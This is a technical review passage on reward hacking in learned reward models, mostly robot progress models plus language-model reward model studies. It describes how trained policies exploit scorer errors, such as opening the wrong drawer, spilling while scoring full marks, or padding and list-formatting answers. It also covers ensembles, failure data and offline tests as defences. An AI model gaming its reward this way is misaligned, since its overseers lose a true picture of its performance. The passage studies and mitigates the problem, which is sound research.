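Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more practical definition of reward hacking. They start from a *reference policy*, usually the one training starts from, and consider learned rewards that correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that hacking occurs if the policy optimal for the learned reward has a lower true return than the reference policy.

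This test checks whether optimisation made things worse than they were at the start, and a team can run it on a trained policy. But it can miss a serious fault. The policy Luo and colleagues trained with Robometer passes because its success rate rose, even though it also opened the wrong drawer more often.

### How optimisation selects errors

Training tries many behaviours and keeps those with high learned rewards. It therefore favours behaviour that the reward model overrates, even if that model is right on average.

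Suppose K behaviours have independent errors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and spread σ. The chance that a given error exceeds tσ falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about K × e^(−t²/2) of the errors will exceed that level. This number reaches 1 when t = √(2 ln K), which puts the largest error near

σ√(2 ln K).

The approximation is good for large K and somewhat too high otherwise.

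| Behaviours compared | σ√(2 ln K) | Average size of the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ | 4.86σ |

Random reward errors are most dangerous near the goal, because a good progress model is designed to give high scores to failures that come close. Suppose the errors have standard deviation σ = 0.1, and a success that scores 0.9 is compared with a thousand failures. If the failures should score 0.1, the highest will score about 0.42, well below the success. If they are near misses that should score 0.6, the highest will score about 0.92, above the success.

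Selection on random errors need not make behaviour worse as optimisation continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider the case in which true quality is Gaussian too. The share of the apparent improvement that is real is then

(variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of the error).

If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, 80% of every apparent gain is real, however strong the selection. True quality rises less than the learned score, but it never falls. For it to fall, the errors must be of another kind, such as a few very large ones or errors that grow as behaviour becomes less familiar.

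### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a decline in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

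They used two kinds of optimisation. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far each had moved from the starting policy by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

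best-of-n: d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases true quality first rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the learned score continues to rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

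They attribute most of the fall, represented by the β term, to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models and more data reduced the fall, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a safe divergence limit for one method does not apply to the other.

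Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimization.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the effect of the amount of training data, for which the original study had found no clean rule. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best true quality that optimisation could reach grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

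Their explanation uses the selection calculation again, this time for true quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of these is relevant to a given question, the data can at best help the policy choose among about 2pM answers. For a policy with a KL divergence of at most B,

average gain ≤ σ_q √(2 × min{B, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ_q is the spread of true quality. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the data support a gain of at most 3.6σ_q, and allowing a divergence above 6.4 cannot raise that limit. More movement only gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

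Without label noise, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak scores. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the two were statistically indistinguishable. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so they tested the effect of data more directly than the effect of reinforcement learning.

Neither gold-model study includes errors in the gold standard itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say their set-up leaves out cases like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The curves describe single answers from language models, so a robotics team cannot take a numerical limit from them. The curves do show that a rising learned reward is no evidence that true performance is still rising.

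A rare behaviour can also become dominant within the range of KL divergence covered by these experiments. A policy that always does something the starting policy did once in a thousand attempts has a KL divergence from it of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Fairly ordinary optimisation could therefore make the misjudged behaviour in the earlier test-set example dominant.

### False positives and false negatives

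Designers often have to choose between a strict success test that misses real successes and a lenient one that accepts failures. A simple calculation shows when each error matters. Suppose the test runs once at the end of an episode, misses a share f of successes and accepts a share a of failures. A policy that truly succeeds with probability q then appears to succeed with probability

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − f − a).

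Suppose the reward misses a fraction f of successes and counts a fraction a of failures as successes. If f and a are the same for all behaviour and add up to less than 1, a better policy always appears better. With f = 0.5 and a = 0.1, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 46% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 70 percentage points to 28, which gives training a weaker signal.

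The harm comes from errors that affect some behaviours more than others. Suppose a robot has two good methods, with success rates of 90% and 70%, and the test misses two thirds of the better method's successes. The robot will use the other method, at a regret of 0.2. If the test instead accepts a useless behaviour 95% of the time, the robot will choose that behaviour, and the regret is 0.9. False negatives do serious harm only if the alternatives to the method they penalise are poor, whereas false positives can give a failing behaviour the highest score. Because optimisation favours the highest-scoring behaviour, one such behaviour may be enough for training to produce a policy that fails.

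Huang and colleagues tested this difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent crosses hazardous rooms to collect keys and open doors. They replaced the vision-language model with simulated rewards based on the agent's exact position, so they could control the errors. Most agents also received a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The table shows how often agents reached the exit of a three-room section, averaged over five runs.

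| Reward for following instructions | Novelty bonus | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% |
| Correct | No | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% |
| Correct | Yes | 100% |
| Small rewards for coming near a target | Yes | 73.3% |
| Correct places, but in any order | Yes | 16.7% |

The researchers treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as having a reward that misses every success. That agent still reached the exit every time, whereas false positives stopped many agents from reaching it. When the order of instructions didn't matter, agents went for the final instruction, to walk to the door, without first fetching the key.

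In the first two rows, the agent had no novelty bonus. It never reached the exit without instruction rewards, but reached it every time with correct ones. Missing rewards were harmless only when the novelty bonus gave the agent another reason to explore. SOLE-R1's robots had no other reward, and they often failed because the model missed real progress.

In a further test, Huang and colleagues either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added a reward a tenth as large to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage, but equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of errors. If a game has 10 subgoals and 10,000 irrelevant states, 10% means one missing reward or a thousand false ones. So the experiment shows that agents exploit even small false rewards, but not that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

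The paper also shows that a particular bound has no simple form when the reward overestimates. It presents this as a theoretical argument that overestimates cause unlimited loss, but reaching the goal is worth 1 in its setting, so the regret cannot exceed 1. The paper also adds its rewards directly to the game's own reward. If it used the potential form instead, a consistent false positive would cancel over the episode.

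Their proposed reward, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. It replaces continuous similarity scores with a single payment when the score passes a threshold, which they set so that about 90% of known good examples pass. It then reduces the payment for instructions that the model detects suspiciously often:

reward = max(1 − p, 0) if the score passes the threshold, otherwise 0,

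where p is that instruction's share of all detections in the previous round of training. An instruction responsible for 40% of detections would pay 0.6. This correction responds to frequency, whether or not the detections are false.

The next table gives game scores for Pixl2R, which evaluates single frames and is one of the two reward models tested. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
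|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Original similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the agent did worse with the original similarity score than with no extra reward. With BiMI, it did better than with no extra reward in Montezuma's Revenge and in Minigrid, a maze game in which the agent must touch objects in order. Adding the novelty bonus to BiMI gave a clear further gain in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Minigrid the combination was only slightly better than the novelty bonus alone.

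In Crafter, BiMI's frequency correction hurt performance because it reduces the reward for common actions, and an agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive. An agent trained with the threshold but not the correction scored 10.7, still well below the 16.8 it achieved with no extra reward. A stricter learned reward can still be worse than none, and the simplest way to check is to train an agent without it.

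## Training and testing the progress model on failed behaviour

Many of a progress model's false positives arise because most of its training videos show robots succeeding. When the labels are based on time, the model learns to estimate how late in a successful attempt an image would appear. It therefore also gives high scores to images from failed attempts that resemble the late stages of a successful one.

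Elapsed time is a noisy label for progress, even in successful attempts. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies T-shirt folding, where flattening the shirt takes a few movements in one video and many in another, so a flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. To reduce this noise, people mark where each subtask starts and ends, and each completed subtask adds its average share of the total time to the label. If picking up and flattening the shirt take half the time on average, a flattened shirt always gets 0.5. This removes much of the noise, but the labels still describe only successful attempts.

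### A perfect score that rewards a spill

Suppose a robot must pour nuts from a cup onto a plate. One progress model scores the share of nuts that have left the cup, and another scores the share on the plate. The two scores are the same in a good pour, but if a quarter of the nuts land on the plate and the rest on the table, the first model gives a score of 100% and the second gives 25%.

| Frame | Good pour, either model | Spill, cup model | Spill, plate model |
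|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

On good pours, both models correlate perfectly with frame order and have zero error against true progress. Tests that use only good pours therefore can't distinguish them, and neither can training on good pours, because both models fit the labels equally well. But the cup model gives a robot full reward for emptying the cup onto the table.

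*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) shows a real case much like this. Human annotators scored a failed pour at 0.4, but Robometer's score for the same video rose to 0.77 based only on the cup's motion.

### Making and collecting failures

To tell the two models apart, the training data must include attempts in which the cup empties but the plate doesn't fill. The easiest way to get such examples is to alter videos of successes.

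*Reversed video* plays part of a good attempt backwards, with labels that fall as the video runs back, to teach a model that progress can be lost. Chen and colleagues trained their model with and without it. The error on held-out demonstrations was almost the same, 0.009 with reversed video and 0.008 without. But when the models sorted 36 real robot attempts at folding into successes, partial successes and failures, the one trained with reversed video was right on 35 and the other on 30. For unloading dishes, the numbers were 30 and 27. The model trained with reversed video recognised more of the failures there but missed two of the twelve successes.

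Reversed video cannot imitate most physical accidents. A dropped object falls forwards in time, as Liang, Lin and colleagues point out, whereas a reversed pour shows nuts flying up from the plate into the cup. A model trained on reversed video may learn to recognise backward playback and still miss a spill.

*Relabelled instructions* are new instructions paired with existing videos. Robometer's training pairs some videos with the instruction for a different task and sets their progress to 0. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write instructions that a video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would get partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and none for an instruction to clean the pot.

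This training teaches a model to use the instruction, but every video still shows competent movement, with no slips or spills. A model can also learn that a towel-folding video doesn't match a drawer instruction without learning to distinguish "middle" from "upper". Robometer had this kind of training, yet in Luo and colleagues' experiment it gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer.

*Clipped attempts* are successful attempts cut short, with the instruction unchanged. They give a model examples of partial progress that look like a robot stopping early, but they can't show a robot that carries on to the end and fails the task. Later cuts also usually deserve higher scores, so clipping does little to discourage a model from basing its scores on elapsed time.

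*Injected errors* are disturbances to the robot's actions that lead to failures through the physics of the scene. Removing simulated failures of this kind from SOLE-R1's training made reward hacking much worse. SOLE-R1's developers used random actions, whereas Thiruvenkadam and colleagues script specific mistakes. They rebuild a real scene in simulation and replay one successful attempt with a single stage changed, for example by leaving the gripper open, releasing the object early or shifting the goal position. The simulator scores the result by counting how many of five milestones the robot reached in order, with each worth 0.2. They keep a failure only if two different simulators agree on its label.

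Simulated failures have exact labels, but they are limited to what the simulator can model and what the script or random noise produces. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that physically implausible failures can introduce artefacts that a policy later exploits. Realistic images may matter too. Untextured scenes were as useful as realistic ones with five simulated attempts per task, but with ten, only the realistic scenes improved the reward model, although the two versions also ran in different simulators.

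*Recorded real failures* contain the slips, spills and collisions that the other methods leave out. They take robot time to collect and are hard to label frame by frame, so Robometer compares whole attempts instead. They are also incomplete, because a policy that never lifts a cup produces no examples of spilling from it. The failures that matter for a reward may appear only after training has improved the policy.

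### Which failures are worth paying for

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four sources of failures by using each to adapt Robometer. For the most laborious source, an operator guided the arm through a mistake by hand, reset the scene and replayed the movement on camera. The other three were attempts by an existing robot policy, videos of a person making mistakes with their own hands, and the scripted simulations. They then used each adapted model to train a robot on three real tasks.

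The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. The hand-guided failures gave the best average, but failures that took less effort to collect came close. Much of the improvement was on stacking cups. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original model wrongly scored the scene at about 0.5 before the robot had moved any. Training with that reward cut the success rate from 45% to 5%.

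Adding more failures sometimes made the reward model worse. Ten policy attempts per task helped about as much as five hand-guided failures, but with twenty attempts the model scored worse on recorded attempts than with no adaptation. Training time grew with the amount of data, so overtraining may be the cause. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The reward in training included a human judgement of success, so these results provide little evidence about a reward in which the model also decides when the task is complete.

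*Dream2Reward* (2026) offers some evidence that failure data is not always necessary. Its reward model learns only from successful demonstrations, and robots trained with it had the highest success rate on all four real tasks, with 50 trials per task. But those robots learned from a fixed set of 100 recorded attempts per task, so training could not generate new behaviour and reinforce whatever the reward model overrated. A lack of failure data should do most harm when training can do this.

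### What the offline tests miss

A team can test a progress model on recorded attempts before any robot trains with it. The most common test is the correlation between the model's scores and frame order in successful videos, often called *value-order correlation*. Its main weakness is the one in the nut example, which Liang and colleagues measured. They trained versions of Robometer on different data and also tested how well each ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random ranking scores about 0.

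| Training signal | Frame-order correlation | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Time labels and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Time labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The frame-order score hardly changed while the ranking score doubled. The frame-order score can even be higher for the model that ranks worse. On a separate set of robot failures, a general vision-language model fine-tuned on that data had a frame-order correlation of 0.70 and a ranking score of 0.07, while Robometer, without fine-tuning, had 0.65 and 0.44.

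The choice of test videos can inflate the result further. *SRPO*, a paper on training robot policies, uses a benchmark whose 700 successes were hand-picked because they advance steadily without setbacks. Its method's average correlation of 0.99 on real-robot data partly reflects that selection. The benchmark also measures the gap between the final scores of successes and failures, which is closer to what a reward needs.

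Success classification tests that separation directly, but the result depends on which failures the test contains. Suppose it has 90 obvious failures and 10 near misses, and a model scores every success above the obvious failures but below the near misses. A randomly chosen success then scores higher than a randomly chosen failure 90% of the time, which gives an AUC (a standard measure of classification) of 0.9. That looks good, but a policy trained with this model would move towards the near misses. It is therefore better to report the false-positive rate for each kind of failure.

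Average error on a graded scale has a similar problem, because it counts scores that are too high and scores that are too low equally. Lee and colleagues score attempts from 1 to 5, where 5 is perfect and 4 is a near miss that fails one minor requirement. If a test contains equal numbers of successes and near misses, a model whose only mistake is scoring every success 4 has the same average error as one whose only mistake is scoring every near miss 5, but only the second gives the robot full reward for an unfinished task.

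Liang, Lin and colleagues address this with matched comparisons from real attempts: movement that had its intended effect against movement that didn't, a satisfied requirement against a broken one, and an achievement that lasted against one that the robot later undid. The best of the 27 systems they tested ranked whole attempts well enough to choose among finished recordings, but their moment-by-moment scores followed the usual course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but worst at detecting lost progress, perhaps because its training covers only the end state of a video.

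Comparing the model's rankings with human rankings can account for faults that nobody defined in advance, such as a clumsy grasp or a risky movement. But the comparison tests only the order of attempts, so a model can rank every pair correctly and still give the best failed attempt a score of 0.96, above a success threshold of 0.95.

### Three reward models against human judges

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, ICML 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human judgement. It uses RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites choose a task and run several robot policies on it from similar starting positions, without knowing which policy is which. The evaluators score each attempt from 0 to 100 and explain some of their preferences in writing.

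Tian and colleagues tested three models. ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and from synthetic failures made from them. GVL uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score video frames. The third, from Tan and colleagues' *Robo-Dopamine*, is a robot-specific progress model. For each pair of attempts with different human scores, a model was correct if its own scores, summed over each video, ranked the two attempts in the same order as the human scores. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

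On picking up and placing objects, the three models were right on 72% to 77% of pairs. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. A second human judge would disagree with the first on some pairs, so no model is likely to reach 100%. Adding up the scores may also favour longer videos. Still, a policy trained on tool use with the weakest of these models would get a signal about which attempts people prefer that is barely better than chance.

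Two videos show mistakes that the scores did not reflect. In one, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In the other, nuts spilled outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The researchers then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common mistakes made little or no difference. Descriptions with images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where a typical mistake is grabbing the wrong object, but did not help on tool use. Adding a score for every moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

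The failures had no moment-by-moment labels, so the researchers used GVL to score the same pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. The method therefore uses human preferences from the test tasks. The gain is good evidence that showing a model failures of a task helps it on that task, but weaker evidence that failures from one task help with another.

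Tian and colleagues also consider the objection that the real problem is missing information, such as touch and force. They reply that people judged these attempts accurately without it. That is a fair answer for a visible spill, but not when the robot's hand blocks the view. They doubt that better uncertainty estimates could replace failure data, because a team with only successful examples can't measure a false-positive rate.

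### RoboReward and Robometer as training rewards

RoboReward combines successful demonstrations from many robots, relabelled and clipped versions of those demonstrations, and natural successes and failures from RoboArena. Lee and colleagues trained on 45,072 examples and tested on 2,831 that people had checked. The two sets shared no task descriptions. Their 8-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.67 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.89 for the same model before this training. GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model they tested, had an average error of 0.69.

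They also retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version without some of its synthetic failures.

| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or relabelled instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The table does not fully support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a general reward model needs synthetic failures in addition to real ones from one type of robot. Outside RoboArena, the test failures were made by the same relabelling and clipping as the synthetic training failures, so a model trained on such examples should do better on them. The synthetic examples made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural failures. Whether they help with natural failures on other robots remains open.

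The model did work as a training reward on a real robot arm, where it scored each finished attempt while the robot practised two tasks that were new to it.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials. On the first task, the human judge outperformed RoboReward by 25 percentage points, which roughly indicates how much the learned model's errors lowered the success rate.

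Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 attempts from three institutions, in scenes that none of the compared models had seen in training. Its ranking score was 0.64, against 0.50 for the better RoboReward model. When they trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it still scored 0.55, so part of the advantage comes from the training method.

On a real robot, Robometer supplied both the progress reward and the success test. Success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% for the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Its relabelled instructions had evidently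 not prevented this. The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, since Lee and colleagues designed it to score finished attempts, not every step.

### Do better offline scores lead to better policies?

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that reward accuracy correlated strongly with policy success (0.83). They took versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on recorded attempts, and used each to train policies on three tasks. In Liang and colleagues' simulated tests, robots also learned faster with the versions of Robometer that ranked attempts better.

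Two studies with other training methods also suggest that more accurate rewards lead to better policies. Chen and colleagues used reward models to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate most. With their own model, the robot folded a crumpled T-shirt in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 3 of 12 with the less accurate ReWiND. *Grana* (2026) compared four reward sources on two real tasks, and those with lower error on recorded attempts produced equal or better policies. The samples are small, however, and on each task Grana's own reward model beat its closest competitor by only three successful trials.

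Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a much weaker relation on a real robot. They compared offline scores with policy success for five versions of Robometer on three tasks, 15 pairs in all. The correlation was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. A success rate of 60% over 20 trials also has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which would obscure even a strong relation.

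Differences in what each study compared may help explain their differing results. Lee and colleagues compared models ranging from one with no reward training to one that was fully trained, so large differences in quality could dominate. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared variants of a model that was already good. The one clearly bad case among their 15, the original Robometer on stacking cups, had poor offline scores and produced the worst policy.

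Good offline scores also don't guarantee a large benefit on a new task. In *RynnValue* (2026), robots practising four real tasks succeeded 48.8% of the time with a sparse reward, 52.5% with Robometer and 72.5% with RynnValue's own reward model. A better policy doesn't prove that the reward model's scores are right either, because exploration and the learning algorithm also affect the result.

A team can therefore use offline tests to reject a model that scores the cups as half stacked when the robot has not yet moved. To choose between two models that pass, it should briefly train a policy with each and have people judge the policies' attempts.

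## Ensembles, extra camera views and agreement checks

A team can run several progress models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. This helps when the models make different mistakes, because if one overrates a behaviour, most of the others will give it an ordinary score. Combining scores does not help with a *shared error*, which all the models make on the same input. A shared error is likely if every model uses images from the same camera and the robot's hand hides the block.

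### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose three progress models score a frame in which the gripper hides the block. Two score it as a successful grasp, at 0.9 and 0.8, while the third gives 0.1. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean, 0.6. Taking the minimum, 0.1, is more cautious. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. If the penalty is the standard deviation of the three scores, 0.36, the result is 0.24.

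Now suppose all three models give 0.4 to a gripper touching the block and 0.2 to a gripper near it, when the gripper and block are in plain view.

| Rule | Score for the hidden grasp | Its rank among the three views |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | First |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.24 | Second |
| Minimum | 0.10 | Last |

The mean rewards a false grasp if the robot has missed the block, but the minimum discourages a real grasp, which the robot needs to learn. The size of the penalty also matters in methods that subtract a multiple λ of the variance. The variance here is only 0.13, so λ = 0.5 would lower the score to 0.54 and the hidden grasp would still rank first.

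In potential-based shaping, any of these rules can supply the potential, and the choice affects only how fast the robot learns. But the code should combine the models' scores before taking the change. Suppose a move raises one model's score by 0.4 and another's by 0.1, and moving back lowers each score by the same amount it rose. If the code takes the lower change each time, the robot gets +0.1 and then −0.4, so it loses 0.3 on a harmless round trip.

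The choice of rule matters more in the success test. Applying the threshold to the minimum score means that every model must accept the attempt as a success. Suppose each of three models accepts 5% of failures and misses 10% of successes. If their errors are independent, the unanimous test accepts about one failure in 8,000 but misses 27% of successes. If all three accept the same failures, the test still accepts 5% of all failures.

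### What ensembles achieved with language models

The founding experiments used language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adopted the set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stands in for the true reward. In half the experiments, they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

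All three rules beat the average single reward model when picking the best of up to 12,500 answers per question, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, true quality still declined under the mean as selection grew stronger, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline on their own and prevented it when combined with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent the decline, which reduced performance. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little.

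Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed. When the policy trained on the mean, the variance between members grew to two to three times its starting value, or more. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. So the policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that only some members overrated, which is the kind of error an ensemble can detect.

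Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for the other kind, using human preference data and varying how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Some of their five-member ensembles combined models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

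The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on answers that optimisation had selected. Two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. When the more varied ensemble was used for best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy in 90% of cases. The figure was 87.3% with the less varied ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

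Even the most varied ensembles let the policy exploit errors that all their members shared:

- In a chat assistant trained for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the source doubled too.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vaguer summary contains less that could be wrong.

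No combination rule can correct an error that every ensemble member shares. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that region.

The model used as the judge can share the ensemble's errors. In this experiment, the judge was a larger reward model that had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they saw more cases in which reinforcement learning made answers worse. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several expert sub-networks and merges them into one reward model, to avoid having to run an ensemble. Policies trained with most versions of this model reached higher scores from a gold reward model than policies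 trained with ensembles of four, though the scores still fell after their peak. But the gold model had also learned from the same preference data as the models it was used to test, so it may have missed errors that came from that data.

### Why ten scorers can count as two

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble of partly similar scorers is worth. Suppose each of J scorers has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error contains J terms for the scorers' own variances and J(J − 1) terms for pairs:

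Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² / J_eff,

where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

J_eff is the number of independent scorers that would do equally well. Ten scorers at ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Scorers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

However many scorers a team adds, J_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. In Afrin and Shihab's own tests, four language reward models counted as about 1.5.

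Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same quantity for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Many of these items also divided the human annotators, but difficulty, as measured by their disagreement, explained only a small part of the gap.

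A J_eff of 1.8 still helps against random errors. If errors are normally distributed, an overestimate that a single scorer makes once in 1,000 behaviours occurs only about once in 65,000 when ten scorers are averaged at ρ = 0.5. This calculation treats each behaviour's error as an independent random draw. Averaging gives no protection against a pose that all ten scorers overrate every time.

### What the scores alone cannot reveal

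It is tempting to treat disagreement as a warning light and agreement as an all-clear. Afrin and Shihab show why agreement does not justify that. If the scorers have no constant differences in their scores, the expected disagreement between them, measured as a variance, is

σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

Disagreement and the variance of the mean error always add up to σ². With ten scorers at ρ = 0, disagreement is 0.9σ² and the mean error has variance 0.1σ². At ρ = 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.09σ² and the variance of the mean error rises to 0.91σ². For scorers of a given accuracy, the mean is therefore less accurate when they disagree less.

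They also prove that no analysis of the scores can recover a shared error without further assumptions. Let q be the true quality of a behaviour and e the scorers' shared error, so that each score is q + e. Now suppose the true quality were q + h and every scorer's error were e − h, where h is any function of the behaviour that averages to zero. The two changes cancel, so every score would be the same.

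For example, suppose all the scorers give 0.8 to a grasp hidden by the hand and 0.4 to an attempt in plain view, and the two are equally common. Those scores could be exactly right, or the true values could be 0.5 and 0.7, in which case every scorer overrates the hidden grasp and underrates the visible attempt by 0.3. The scorers agree perfectly in both cases, but the hidden grasp is the better behaviour only in the first. More scorers, better weights or a stricter penalty for disagreement cannot distinguish the two cases, because they all start from the same scores.

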